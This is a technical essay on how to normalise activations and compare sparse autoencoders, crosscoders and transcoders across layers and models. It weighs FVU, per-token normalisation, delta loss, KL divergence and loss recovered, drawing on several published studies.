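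The form of the penalty also affects how many small decoder norms remain. If a latent with decoder norm 1 at one layer gains a norm of 0.1 at a second, a penalty on the sum of the norms, as in Lindsey and colleagues' crosscoders, rises by 0.1. A penalty on the norm of the joined vector rises by √1.01 − 1, about 0.005, so it leaves many small norms in place that the sum would remove. Lindsey and colleagues say that the joined penalty gives a better tradeoff between error and the total number of active latents, but they use the sum, which is more suitable for finding latents specific to a layer or model.

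Jiralerspong and Bricken use BatchTopK, which fixes the average number of active latents over a batch and has no L1 penalty. Their standard crosscoder still does not cleanly separate Llama latents from Qwen latents. Among the 500 latents with the most extreme ratios on each side, the mean ratio R is 0.89 for Llama and 0.17 for Qwen, so even these have sizeable decoders in the other model. To check this independently, they used a separately trained linear map to carry the latents' directions from one model to the other, and asked a language model whether adding each direction had the same effect on both models' text. Many of the supposedly model-specific latents transferred well.

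Their alternative is to reserve 5% of the dictionary for each model and fix those latents' decoders for the other model at zero. Rescaling the activations cannot move these latents into the shared group. But the developer must choose their number in advance, and the scales still affect which concepts they represent. In tests on synthetic data, this design found more of the truly model-specific concepts but also produced more false positives.

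Plots of one latent across layers have the same problem. Lindsey and colleagues found that most latents' decoder norms peak at one layer and fall off on either side, often gradually. Some of the fall after the peak could come from normalisation. If one layer writes a direction into the residual stream and no later layer changes it, the direction's length stays the same while the stream's norm grows. In a model that grows like GPT-2 XL, the latent's normalised decoder norm would drop by about 4% per layer, to 41% of its peak after 20 layers. The normalised plot is probably more useful, since later sublayers read the stream after normalisation, but it does not show whether the model removed the direction or left it unchanged.

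Lawson and colleagues describe each latent by the share of its total activation at each layer. Without their standardisation, a latent with activations of 1 and 1 at two layers could instead have 1 and 8, and 89% of its activation would appear to belong to the later layer.

### Should every layer count equally?

With equal weights, missing 10% of the variance counts the same at every layer. One objection is that some layers contain little worth explaining. Suppose the linear map in *ReSAE* predicts 90% of a layer's variance. Scaling makes the remaining 10% as large as a whole layer's activations, and a full dictionary of 65,536 latents is used to explain it. If most of that 10% were noise, most of those latents would be wasted. In a crosscoder or multi-layer SAE, this would leave fewer latents for the other layers, because all the layers share one dictionary.

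The other objection to weighting FVU equally is that the same FVU can raise the model's loss more at one site than at another. McDougall and colleagues found roughly the same FVU for SAEs on the residual stream, MLP outputs and attention outputs, but the residual stream SAEs consistently had a higher delta loss. In Lawson and colleagues' results, the dictionary for Llama 3.2 3B has a higher FVU than the one for Gemma 2 2B (0.30 against 0.21) but a much lower delta loss (0.35 against 1.48).

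These are good objections to treating equal weights as a measure of importance, but they don't support going back to raw scale. Given layer normalisation, there is little reason to think that the last layers of GPT-2 XL matter 60 times as much as the first. Early errors also pass through every later layer, which is, if anything, a reason to give them more weight.

Poduval and colleagues' results also suggest that small remainders can matter. On Pythia-1.4B, with SAEs at layers 0, 6, 12 and 18, *ReSAE* explained 78% to 86% of the variance in the original activations, compared with 82% to 90% for ordinary SAEs. But when they replaced all four layers with reconstructions computed from the model's unmodified activations, *ReSAE* gave lower prediction loss at every sparsity level. With 320 active latents, its loss was 2.40, compared with 2.26 for the intact model. When each replacement instead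 affected the input to the next, ordinary SAEs did better with few active latents, and *ReSAE* did better with 160 or 320. Both methods give every layer a dictionary of the same size, so these results are evidence about which part of the activations to reconstruct, and only indirectly about how to weight layers.

A developer who wants the weights to reflect each layer's importance has to measure importance separately, for instance by how much errors at each layer harm the model's predictions. Until then, equal weights are a sensible default if the developer reports FVU for each layer as well as the average. An average of 0.10 over 48 layers could mean 0.10 at every layer, or 0.05 at 40 layers and 0.35 at the other eight.

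## Normalising each token as layer normalisation does

Per-token normalisation divides each activation by its own norm, so every token's vector has the same length at every site in every model. Scaling each site by a single constant can give layers equal weight, but it leaves the relative lengths of vectors within a site unchanged. If one token's activation is thirty times as long as its neighbours', the same relative error on it still counts 900 times as much in the squared error.

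In the usual design, attention, the MLP and the final step that predicts the next token all read the stream through a normalisation, so no weight matrix after the site multiplies the raw vector. Suppose an SAE makes an error of length 20 on each of two tokens, one of norm 100 and one of norm 3,000. Raw squared error treats these errors as equally bad, but the next sublayer receives an error of about 20% on the first token and 0.7% on the second. If we want an SAE to reproduce what the model computes with, we should measure error on the normalised vector that the sublayers receive.

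Raw and normalised activations can differ a great deal. Delisle and Tan found that the single direction in which Pythia-160M's activations vary most accounts for 64% of the variance in the last layer's raw output and 6% after the final normalisation. An SAE trained on that raw output would get most of its score from a direction that accounts for very little of the variance in the input to the prediction step.

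The stream's length does still affect how far each sublayer's update turns it. Whether models make use of this is a separate question.

### OpenAI's recipe

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 small and on a family of OpenAI models that share GPT-4's architecture, including GPT-4. Their preprocessing takes two steps. Let m be the mean of an activation's d coordinates, and **1** the vector whose coordinates are all 1.

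s = ‖x − m**1**‖

u = (x − m**1**) ÷ s

The vector u has length 1. Layer normalisation, before it applies its gain, would output √d·u, so the SAE trains on what a sublayer receives, up to a constant and the gain. The rest is an ordinary TopK SAE:

f = TopK(W(u − b))

û = Df + b

Training minimises ‖u − û‖². The reported score divides this error by the error of always predicting the mean activation:

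normalised error = average of ‖u − û‖² ÷ average of ‖u − ū‖²

where ū is the mean of the normalised activations. This is FVU computed on u in place of x.

The division is still necessary after normalising because the denominator can differ between sites. Every u has length 1, so the denominator equals 1 − ‖ū‖², which is smaller when the tokens at a site point in more similar directions. If two SAEs both have an average error of 0.10, and ‖ū‖² is 0.1 at one site and 0.6 at the other, their normalised errors are 0.11 and 0.25.

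To see what the training loss measures in the model's own units, undo the two steps. The reconstruction becomes x̂ = m**1** + sû, so x − x̂ = s(u − û) and

‖u − û‖² = ‖x − x̂‖² ÷ s²

Each token's loss is therefore its squared error as a fraction of its own squared length, once the mean of the coordinates is out.

Normalising each token suits the 64-token sequences that Gao and colleagues fed to their models. The first token in a GPT-2 sequence tends to have an extreme norm. If its norm is thirty times that of each of the other 63 tokens, it accounts for 93% of the sequence's total squared norm, and an SAE trained on raw error would mostly learn to reconstruct that token. After normalisation, its share falls to 1/64, or 1.6%.

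Researchers still normalise activations this way. *ScopeSAE* (Zeng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) trains one TopK SAE across layers 3 to 11 of Llama 3.2 1B. For each token, it trains only on the activation from the layer that most affects the model's next-token prediction, as measured by the gradient. The SAE therefore receives vectors from nine layers, with very different norms. Zeng and colleagues subtract the mean of each vector's coordinates and divide by their standard deviation, keeping both numbers to restore the original scale later. They also divide each token's loss by the squared length of the normalised vector, to make the loss independent of scale. This division has almost no effect, because every normalised vector already has the same squared length, 2,048.

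Subtracting the coordinate mean is also a slight mismatch in this case, because Llama's RMSNorm does not subtract it. Llama's sublayers can therefore use a component that the SAE never has to reconstruct. That component is one direction out of 2,048 and probably matters little.

Subtracting a fixed vector before normalising departs further from layer normalisation. *Beyond Task Success* (Mai, Zhu and Do, 2026) does this in SAEs trained on robot-control models, subtracting a learned bias from each activation, then its coordinate mean, and dividing by the norm of what is left. This gives each token the same distance from the bias, whereas layer normalisation gives each token the same distance from zero. If a token has norm 100 but lies only 1 unit from the bias, an error of length 0.5 counts as 25% of the token's squared length after this normalisation, but as only 0.0025% at a sublayer's input.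 The variant may still be a good way to find latents, but it can no longer be justified by what sublayers read.

### Which errors count

Take two tokens. One has norm 100 and the SAE reconstructs it with an error of length 20. The other has norm 3,000 and an error of length 150. (Assume for simplicity that both coordinate means are zero.) Pooling the squared errors and dividing by the pooled squared norms gives

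(20² + 150²) ÷ (100² + 3,000²) = 22,900 ÷ 9,010,000 ≈ 0.0025

while averaging the two tokens' own relative errors gives

(0.04 + 0.0025) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.021

The second figure is about eight times the first, for the same SAE and reconstructions. The pooled figure nearly equals the long token's relative error because that token accounts for 99.9% of the squared norm.

The same weights affect training. Halving the short token's error, from 20 to 10, lowers the pooled squared error by 300. Reducing the long token's error from 150 to 149 lowers it by 299. An SAE trained on raw error therefore gains almost as much from the second improvement as from the first, even though the second would probably make no noticeable difference to any sublayer. Under per-token normalisation, the first improvement lowers the loss about 900 times as much as the second.

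Dropping the long tokens from training would also stop them from dominating, but an SAE trained that way fails on them. Delisle and Tan trained an SAE on GPT-2 without the activations whose norm was more than ten times the median. It did slightly better than a standard SAE on ordinary tokens, but its FVU on all tokens was 3.5, far worse than predicting the mean. The model's loss with the reconstructions in place was 5.32, compared with 4.11 for a standard SAE and 4.13 for one trained on per-token normalised activations. An SAE therefore has to handle the long tokens if the model is to run on its output at every position, and giving every token the same weight is a reasonable way to do that.

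Normalising the reconstruction as well as the original changes the measure again. This is what happens inside the model when a developer puts a reconstruction in place of the activation, because the next sublayer normalises whatever it receives. Let the reconstruction be x + e, where e is small, and let v = x ÷ ‖x‖ be the direction of x. To first order, the length of the reconstruction is

‖x + e‖ ≈ ‖x‖ + v·e

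Dividing x + e by this length gives

(x + e) ÷ ‖x + e‖ ≈ v + (e − (v·e)v) ÷ ‖x‖

The term (v·e)v is the part of e that points along x. Subtracting it leaves the part perpendicular to x, so the normalised vector moves by

e⊥ ÷ ‖x‖

An error along x has no effect. For instance, a reconstruction equal to x/2 matches x once both are normalised, although its squared error before normalisation is 25% of the squared norm of x. Full layer normalisation also removes an error along **1**.

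Gao and colleagues normalise the original activation but leave the SAE's output as it is. Their loss therefore still includes error in the direction of x, and the SAE must learn to produce vectors of length close to 1.

How much this difference matters depends on the kind of SAE. Suppose the active latents on a token have the best possible strengths for their directions, so that the error is at right angles to the reconstruction, and that the squared error is 20% of the original's squared norm. The reconstruction is then √0.8 ≈ 0.89 times as long as the original. After both are normalised, the squared distance between them is 2 − 2√0.8 ≈ 0.21, almost the same as 0.20. The first-order formula would give 0.16, because it is inaccurate for an error this large. It leaves out the fact that normalising lengthens the reconstruction, and with it the part of the error perpendicular to the original.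 So for a well-fitted SAE, ignoring length changes the score very little.

Normalising each token favours an SAE whose reconstructions are too short. Shortening the same reconstruction by a further 30% raises its squared error from 0.20 to 0.27 but leaves the normalised distance at 0.21. Reconstructions that are too short are typical of SAEs trained with an L1 penalty, which pushes all activations toward zero. Gao and colleagues checked this by keeping the set of active latents fixed and re-optimising their strengths. The strengths tended to rise in ReLU SAEs trained with L1 but showed no such bias in TopK SAEs. Comparing the two kinds on direction alone would therefore miss the L1 SAEs' main weakness.

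### The saved norm is an extra latent

A fixed constant C folds into the SAE's weights after training. The norm of an individual token can't, because it is a different number each time. To put a reconstruction back into the model, the developer has to save s and m for every token and restore them afterwards:

x̂ = D(sf) + sb + m**1**

Written this way, the saved numbers look just like the activations of two extra latents, with direction b for the norm s and direction **1** for m. Both latents are active on every token, but L0 doesn't include them. A TopK SAE with 64 active latents therefore uses 66 numbers per token, which is how Delisle and Tan count it.

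Two more numbers can be a large advantage, because the norm can carry far more information than an ordinary latent, especially if a few tokens have very large norms. The formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to their GPT-4 SAEs implies that going from 64 to 65 active latents, in a dictionary of 131,072, lowers the normalised error by only about 0.25%.

Go back to the tokens of norm 100 and 3,000, and suppose they are at right angles. Consider an "SAE" with no active latents at all, whose bias b points in the direction of the long token. With the saved norms it reconstructs the long token perfectly, and it reconstructs the short one as a vector of length 100 in the wrong direction, for a squared error of 20,000. Its pooled relative error is

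20,000 ÷ 9,010,000 ≈ 0.0022

which beats the 0.0025 of the earlier SAE. On the normalised vectors the same reconstructions have an average error of 1.0, as bad as outputting zero. If a developer trains on normalised activations, restores the norms and then reports ordinary FVU, the score can mostly reflect the saved norms. Scoring on u, as Gao and colleagues do, avoids this. The choice makes a large difference for their GPT-2 dictionaries, as Delisle and Tan found when they scored one in both spaces.

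They also ran the most direct test of the benefit of per-token normalisation. They trained TopK SAEs with 64 active latents on the middle layers of four models, with and without normalisation, and restored the saved numbers before scoring. Their variant subtracts the site's mean activation first, so it is closer to that of Mai and colleagues than to OpenAI's. Content FVU is FVU with the single direction of greatest variance removed, and the last column is the model's prediction loss when the reconstruction replaces the original activations. Each figure averages three training runs.

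| Model | Per-token normalisation | Numbers per token | FVU | Content FVU | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | no | 64 | 0.0043 | 0.137 | 4.114 |
| GPT-2 | yes | 66 | 0.0044 | 0.138 | 4.129 |
| Pythia-1.4B | no | 64 | 0.0091 | 0.221 | 3.196 |
| Pythia-1.4B | yes | 66 | 0.0091 | 0.222 | 3.201 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | no | 64 | 0.0004 | 0.323 | 2.505 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | yes | 66 | 0.0006 | 0.474 | 2.656 |
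| Gemma 2 2B | no | 64 | 0.0440 | 0.198 | 3.042 |
| Gemma 2 2B | yes | 66 | 0.0434 | 0.195 | 3.038 |

Per-token normalisation helped slightly in Gemma, made little difference in GPT-2 and Pythia, and hurt Qwen, where FVU and content FVU both rose by about 47%. We should expect somewhat worse FVU, since these SAEs were trained on a different objective. The loss column is a bigger problem for the argument that SAEs should normalise because of what sublayers read, since an SAE trained on the error that reaches the sublayers should disturb the model less.

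Subtracting the mean may explain the Qwen result. If one token in 100 is 300 times as long as the rest and always points the same way, it moves the mean about three ordinary lengths away from zero. Subtracting that mean adds the same large offset to every ordinary token, and dividing by the norm then shrinks the differences between them. This is a guess, and running OpenAI's exact recipe on Qwen could settle it. The table shows that normalising tokens after centring them does not reliably improve the reconstructions, even with two free numbers per token.

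### There is no single normalised vector

The output of layer normalisation also differs between sublayers. In GPT-2-style models, each layer has one normalisation before attention and another before the MLP, each with its own learned gain for every coordinate. Suppose the attention gains for two coordinates are 2 and 0.5, and the MLP gains are 0.5 and 2. An error of 0.1 in the first coordinate of the normalised vector u becomes a squared error of 0.04 for attention and 0.0025 for the MLP. The same error in the second coordinate swaps these two values. Two SAEs that each make one of these errors have the same score on u, but which is better depends on the sublayer.

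I don't think this objection is decisive.

The gain is the first part of the sublayer's own linear map. A sublayer with weights A and gains g applies A·diag(g) to the same normalised vector as every other sublayer that reads the activation. Sublayers are sensitive to different directions whether or not the developer normalises, so the objection applies equally to raw squared error.

Only the next attention sublayer reads the activation at a site unchanged. The MLP after it reads the stream plus the attention output, and later layers read the stream after many more additions. If the norm grows as it does in GPT-2 XL, it is about 2.4 times as large after 20 layers, so the squared size of an error that stayed in the stream unchanged would fall by a factor of 5.8 relative to the stream. Normalising by the norm at the site therefore gives the error's relative size at the next sublayer, and overstates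 it for later ones unless the layers in between amplify the error.

### Activations in units that change from token to token

Latents trained on normalised vectors have activations in units of the token's norm. An activation of 0.3 corresponds to 30 of the model's units on a token of norm 100 and 900 on a token of norm 3,000. Converting activations back to the model's units therefore requires a separate number for every token at every site, whereas fixed-scalar rescaling requires only one constant per site.

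Normalising each token is most problematic for tracing how information moves through a model, because sublayer outputs add up in the model's original units. After normalisation, a direction that no later layer changes seems to shrink as the activation norm grows, as it does in plots of crosscoder decoder norms. Sums of normalised activations across layers are also meaningless in both the original and the normalised space. Multiplying each activation by its token's saved norm fixes both problems, but the activations then no longer share a common scale.

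Units that change from token to token can be convenient for interventions. Zeng and colleagues steer their model by adding 10 to a latent's activation, decoding, and restoring the token's original scale. Their normalised vectors have length √2,048 ≈ 45 and their decoder columns have length 1, so the added vector is about 22% as long as the token's activation, whatever its norm. Adding a vector of fixed length in the model's units would change the direction of a short activation much more than that of a long one.

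### Transcoders that read the normalised input

Transcoders can take a normalised vector as input, as those in Gemma Scope do, without most of these drawbacks. The MLP computes its output from that same vector, without the residual stream's norm, so the transcoder has all the information the MLP had. The norm doesn't need to be saved either, because the transcoder doesn't have to reconstruct its input.

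However, its error is a different quantity from OpenAI's normalised error. A transcoder's target is the MLP's output, which the model adds to the stream without rescaling it, and whose size varies from token to token. Unless the developer also normalises each output, tokens with large outputs count more in the loss. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), which trains transcoders on Qwen3-8B, rescales each layer's MLP inputs by one constant and its outputs by another, so that the mean norm of each is the square root of the width. The differences between tokens remain, and they were large enough to need a filter, which drops a token from training if its input or output norm at any layer exceeds 20 times the batch mean. Nearly all the dropped tokens are the first in their sequence.

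A transcoder's FVU therefore can't be compared with the normalised error of an SAE on the residual stream, even if both read unit-length inputs from the same layer. The transcoder's FVU is the share of the MLP's output that it failed to predict, with large outputs weighted more heavily, whereas the SAE's error is the share of the stream's direction that it failed to reconstruct, with every token weighted equally. However, the transcoder's latents write in the model's own units, so researchers can add up their contributions to the stream across layers.

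## Comparing dictionaries by their effect on the model's output

The three kinds of rescaling covered so far compute their scale from the activations alone, but whether an error matters depends on how later layers use those activations. Suppose 100 directions hold equal shares of a site's variance, and the later layers use only 50 of them. One SAE drops 10 of the unused directions and another drops 10 of the used ones. Both have an FVU of 0.10, and rescaling the site by any constant leaves their errors equal, but only the second SAE changes the model's predictions.

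FVU also depends on the coordinates in which the model stores its information. Inserting an invertible matrix M after the site, followed immediately by its inverse, doesn't change what the model computes, but the activation between the two matrices is Mx. If M stretches one direction tenfold, squared errors in that direction become 100 times as large, so the FVU of the reconstruction Mx̂ differs from that of x̂, even though the model's predictions are identical with either reconstruction in place. The earlier z-scoring example, in which two SAEs swapped ranks, is a case of this. Layer normalisation limits a real model's choice of coordinates, but training doesn't guarantee that the directions with the most variance matter most.

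On this view, SAEs can only be compared fairly by their effect on the model's output. The researcher replaces the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction during a forward pass and measures how much the next-token predictions change. This change has the same meaning at layer 5 as at layer 40.

### Delta loss, loss recovered and KL divergence

Let H be the intact model's loss, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Let H* be the loss with the SAE spliced in, and H₀ the loss with the activation set to zero.

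delta loss = H* − H

loss recovered = (H* − H₀) ÷ (H − H₀) = 1 − delta loss ÷ (H₀ − H)

Delta loss is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. A delta loss of 0.1 nats means that the spliced model gives the correct token about 10% less probability, in the geometric average. Loss recovered is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for an SAE that raises the loss as much as zeroing the activation does. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a suite of eight tests for SAEs, uses loss recovered as its main measure of reconstruction.

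The third measure ignores which token came next. It compares the intact model's whole output distribution p with the spliced model's distribution q:

KL divergence = average over positions of Σ p(t) log(p(t) ÷ q(t))

where the sum runs over every token t in the vocabulary. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) gives the normalised version, one minus this divergence divided by the divergence that zeroing causes.

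Delta loss, unlike KL divergence, can be negative. Suppose a vocabulary has two tokens, and the first comes next 70% of the time. The intact model gives each token a probability of 0.5, and the spliced model gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The loss falls from 0.693 to 0.639, so the SAE has improved the model by delta loss, but the KL divergence is 0.22 because the predictions have changed a lot. KL divergence is the better measure if the aim is to reproduce what the model does, including its mistakes.

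### The same FVU at different kinds of site

Lieberum and colleagues report delta loss as their primary measure for the Gemma 2 SAEs and FVU as a secondary one. They computed both on 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens, about 2.1 million tokens, and excluded padding, start and end tokens from the averages. FVU was roughly comparable across the three kinds of site, but delta loss was consistently higher for the residual stream. McDougall and colleagues later found the same pattern in Gemma 3.

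Their explanation is that the stream is the bottleneck through which earlier layers communicate with all later ones, while a single sublayer's output is typically a small fraction of it. A large error in that output is therefore a small error in the stream. For example, if an MLP's output has a fifth of the stream's norm, an error equal to 10% of the output's squared norm is 0.4% of the stream's squared norm. An error equal to 10% of the stream's squared norm is 25 times as large.

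This is good evidence against comparing FVU across different kinds of site, but weaker evidence that no rescaling could work. Dividing the MLP's error by the residual stream's variance, instead of the variance of the MLP's own output, would account for the factor of 25 in the example. It would not account for which directions later layers use, and it is unlikely to reproduce delta loss exactly.

Delta loss can also compare dictionaries trained for different tasks. Lieberum and colleagues found that, at equal L0 in Gemma 2 2B, transcoders raised the loss more than SAEs trained on the MLP's output, whereas earlier work on GPT-2 small had found the opposite. They list several possible reasons for the disagreement, including Gemma 2's different MLP design and a mistake in one of the two implementations.

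### Base-model SAEs on a chat model

Delta loss and FVU also gave different results when Lieberum and colleagues used SAEs trained on the base version of Gemma 2 9B to reconstruct the activations of its chat version. They compared these SAEs with ones trained directly on the chat model, using 1,024 responses that the chat model generated. The base-model SAEs were almost as good by delta loss, but the gap was larger by FVU.

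They speculate that fine-tuning mostly re-weights features the base model already has, and adds some chat-specific features that matter less for next-token prediction. A base-model SAE would miss the new features, which would raise its FVU but hardly affect its delta loss. They also tested a simpler explanation, that the chat model's activations are just a different size. Rescaling them to the base model's average norm lowered L0 but made the tradeoff between error and sparsity very slightly worse.

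If the hypothesis is right, delta loss may not have given the better answer. It is the right measure for someone who wants to run the chat model with the base-model SAE. But someone studying what chat training changed wants the features that the SAE misses, and delta loss would not show that they are missing.

Splicing a base-model SAE into the chat model sometimes lowered the loss when it was measured on users' prompts rather than the model's responses. Lieberum and colleagues point out that post-training doesn't train a model to predict what users write, so there is no particular reason to expect the chat model to do it well. A negative delta loss on users' prompts is therefore weak evidence about the SAE's accuracy.

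### Comparing layers

A nat of loss means the same thing at every layer, but the effect of an SAE's error on the loss depends on the layer. An error near the start of the network passes through nearly all of the model's computation, which may amplify or correct it. Attention can also carry the error to later tokens and disturb the predictions there. An error after the last layer affects only the prediction at its own token.

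A different problem in late layers is that the model's output may no longer depend on what an activation contains. Karvonen and colleagues encountered this problem when adapting a test of how SAEs represent the first letter of a word. The original test measured how much removing latents at the word's token hurt the model's spelling. That effect vanishes in later layers because the model has already moved the information to the final token, where it makes its prediction. They dropped the measurement so that the test would work at every layer.

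An SAE at a late layer could lose the spelling of every word with almost no effect on delta loss, while losing the same information at an early layer would increase it more. If the early SAE has the higher delta loss, its dictionary may be worse, or the model may still have needed more of the information in the SAE's input. Delta loss correctly shows which SAE does more damage, but it can't distinguish between these two explanations.

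### Comparing models

Two models usually start from different losses, so the same rise in loss isn't equivalent in both. For example, a rise of 0.2 nats takes a large model from a loss of 2.0 to 2.2 and a small model from 3.5 to 3.7, but the large model probably needed far more training to lower its loss by that amount. Nats per token also aren't directly comparable if the models split text into tokens differently. At 1.3 tokens per word, 0.10 nats per token is 0.13 nats per word, and at 1.5 tokens per word it is 0.15. Converting to nats per word or per character fixes this if both SAEs are tested on the same text.

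Loss recovered looks like a way to deal with different starting losses, because it divides by the damage from zeroing the activation. But that damage varies enormously between sites. Zeroing the residual stream removes almost everything the model has computed about a token, while zeroing one MLP's output removes a single contribution. Lieberum and colleagues make the same point about replacing activations with their mean, which harms the model far more at the residual stream than at a single sublayer. With made-up but plausible numbers for a model whose loss is 2.5:

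| Site | Loss with activation zeroed | Loss with SAE | Delta loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 12.5 | 3.00 | 0.50 | 95% |
| MLP output | 2.7 | 2.54 | 0.04 | 80% |

The residual stream SAE increases the model's loss more than twelve times as much but gets the higher loss recovered score. Loss recovered is safe for comparing SAEs at one site because they share a baseline, so it ranks them in the same order as delta loss. Using it to compare SAEs across sites or models brings back the problem of choosing a denominator.

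Gao and colleagues reject the zeroing baseline for this reason. They instead estimate how much pretraining compute it would take to train a language model to the same loss as the spliced one. This requires a curve of loss against training compute for the model family. The researcher finds the compute at which the curve reaches H*, the spliced model's loss, and divides it by the compute used to train the original model. When Gao and colleagues spliced an SAE with 16 million latents into GPT-4, five sixths of the way through the network, the loss corresponded to 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute, even though the SAE's loss recovered was 98.2%.

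Both figures correctly describe the same SAE, but the second makes it sound nearly perfect. If zeroing the stream added 10 nats to the loss, for example, the missing 1.8% would be 0.18 nats. Large models improve so slowly with compute that an increase of that size could cancel the improvement from most of the training compute.

However, the compute figure depends on the shape of the curve. Suppose the loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, and the intact model's loss is 2.0. A model trained with 10% of the compute would have a loss of 2.24. If the power were −0.10, reaching that loss would take 32% of the compute. Two models with the same starting loss and the same delta loss can therefore get different scores. This is arguably right, because the model with the power of −0.05 needs a larger increase in compute to make up the difference. In practice, the method is mostly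 useful to developers who have trained several sizes of the same model. A spliced GPT-4 with the same average loss as a smaller model may not have the smaller model's abilities, because its errors may fall on different tokens.

### Noise

Next-token loss varies a great deal from token to token, and an SAE's effect on it is small by comparison. Lieberum and colleagues found that reconstruction error showed clear trends across token positions in the sequence, but delta loss was too noisy for them to measure robustly how it changed with position.

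The best measurements of this problem come from *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026). Chanin trained two groups of SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and scored them repeatedly during training. For the first group, four quite different SAEs (two designs at two sparsity levels), he computed a signal-to-noise ratio, which is the spread between the SAEs' average scores divided by the variation in one SAE's score from checkpoint to checkpoint. For the second group, four similar variants of one design, each trained from three random seeds, he computed the share of the variation in scores that came from the choice of variant, and how well the three seeds agreed on the ranking.

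| Score | Signal-to-noise, different SAEs | Share due to variant, similar SAEs | Rank agreement between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 14.2 | 0.39 | 1.00 |
| Explained variance | 14.2 | 0.39 | 1.00 |
| KL divergence | 10.4 | 0.12 | 0.87 |
| Next-token loss | 8.4 | 0.16 | 0.73 |

In simulations of pure noise, a share above 0.20 occurred in fewer than 0.1% of trials, and a share above 0.10 in about 2%. So reconstruction error reliably separates similar SAEs, while the two splicing scores give only weak evidence. The splicing scores still did better than most alternatives. On the first group, no score outside the reconstruction and splicing measures had a signal-to-noise ratio above 6.6, and Chanin recommends reporting all four of those measures by default.

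These results favour FVU for choosing between SAEs at one site. They don't carry over to comparisons between layers or models, because they come from only one layer of one model and a precise score can still measure the wrong thing. Using more text also reduces noise. Karvonen and colleagues compute loss recovered on 3,200 sequences of 128 tokens, about a fifth of the Gemma Scope sample. Scoring every SAE on the same tokens removes much of the remaining noise.

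There is also evidence that the two kinds of score usually agree at a single site. At a fixed L0, Gao and colleagues found that delta loss and KL divergence follow a clean power law in squared error as the dictionary grows. The relationship depends on the type of SAE, though, and TopK SAEs had a lower delta loss than the other designs at the same squared error. The relationship also no longer held when they changed the number of active latents after training.

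### Saturation

Karvonen and colleagues compared seven SAE designs on Gemma 2 2B. Loss recovered separates the designs clearly below 100 active latents, but most score about the same between 100 and 500, partly because the score compresses small differences. If the baseline's loss is 10 nats above the intact model's, delta losses of 0.05 and 0.10 nats give scores of 99.5% and 99.0%, so doubling the delta loss lowers the score by only half a percentage point. Plotting delta loss on a logarithmic scale makes such differences visible, unless the designs really do converge. That is plausible, since an SAE with several hundred active latents has much more capacity to reconstruct its input.

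### Rare features and random dictionaries

Delta loss averages over tokens, so a feature that the model rarely uses hardly affects it. If a feature is active on one token in 100,000, and removing it from the dictionary raises the loss on that token by 5 nats, delta loss rises by only 0.00005 nats, far below the noise. Rare features may be the ones a safety researcher cares about most. FVU has the same weakness, because it also averages over tokens. Testing on text where the feature matters solves this problem. When Lieberum and colleagues split their results by type of text, delta loss was lowest on a set of formulaic maths problems and highest on multilingual records of the European Parliament, probably because the SAEs had trained mostly on English.

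A good splicing score also doesn't show that the dictionary is meaningful. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested SAEs with a random encoder or decoder that stayed frozen during training. These SAEs did only modestly worse than fully trained ones on next-token loss and KL divergence. SAEs whose decoder could move slightly from its random starting point matched fully trained ReLU SAEs and sometimes beat them. Karvonen and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested parts of the dictionary to reconstruct the activation on their own, score lower than TopK SAEs on loss recovered but are better at keeping separate concepts in separate latents. They call the tradeoff between sparsity and fidelity "necessary but not sufficient" for judging an SAE. That applies to delta loss as much as to FVU, since both measure how well the SAE preserves the activation, not whether its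 latents correspond to anything a person could recognise.

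## Does the size of an activation carry information the model uses?

Per-token normalisation discards each activation's norm before SAE training. This is harmless if the model also discards the norm before using the activation. If the norm affects later computation, an SAE could reconstruct every direction well and still disturb the model by getting the norms wrong, and a score computed on normalised vectors would not include that error.

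Sublayers read only a normalised stream, so *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes the stream's magnitude as nearly arbitrary in the forward pass, although it affects the gradients during training. But sublayers add their outputs to the unnormalised stream, so its norm can still affect later layers.

### Exchanging norms between tokens

The most direct test changes only the norm and measures what happens to the model's output. In *Size Doesn't Matter*, Naihin and Stambler (2026) ran this test on Qwen3-8B without an SAE. At each of three layers, they took 500 random pairs of tokens from different prompts and exchanged either the directions of the two activations or their norms. Exchanging directions caused 87 times as much KL divergence from the normal output as exchanging norms at layer 9, 219 times as much at layer 18, and 2,560 times as much at layer 27. They suggest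 the ratio grows with depth because fewer layers remain in which the norm can influence the direction.

These ratios understate the norm's importance. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the change, so a ratio of 219 corresponds to a factor of about 15 in the size of the disturbance. The two exchanges are also unequal, because exchanging directions replaces everything the activation encodes about its token, while exchanging norms between two ordinary tokens may change the length only slightly.

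In a second test, Naihin and Stambler made larger changes in norm. They multiplied a token's norm by between 0.5 and 5, and compared the damage with that from replacing its direction with a random one. The random direction did 2.2 times as much damage at layer 9, 3.5 times at layer 18 and 11.6 times at layer 27. Direction still mattered more, but at layer 9 changing the norm did nearly half as much damage as randomizing the direction, which suggests that the model does not ignore norms.

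*A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) trained linear probes to detect concepts from raw activations, normalised activations and norms alone, and also found that concept information is mainly in the direction. The paper still treats the norm as a separate quantity that may affect how stable the generated text is. A probe shows what a classifier can read from an activation, which isn't always what the model uses.

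### An encoder with a learned dependence on norm

An ordinary SAE encoder scores each latent by the inner product of the activation with the latent's encoder direction, so the score doubles when the activation doubles in length. Naihin and Stambler replaced this with

score = eᵇ · ‖x‖^α · cos(x, w) + bias

where x is the activation after subtracting the decoder's bias, w is the encoder direction, and b and α are learned. With α = 1 this is an inner product, up to a constant factor, and with α = 0 the score depends only on direction. They tried one α shared by all latents, and a separate α for each latent. The decoder and the loss stay the same, so the SAE must still reconstruct the raw activation, including its length.

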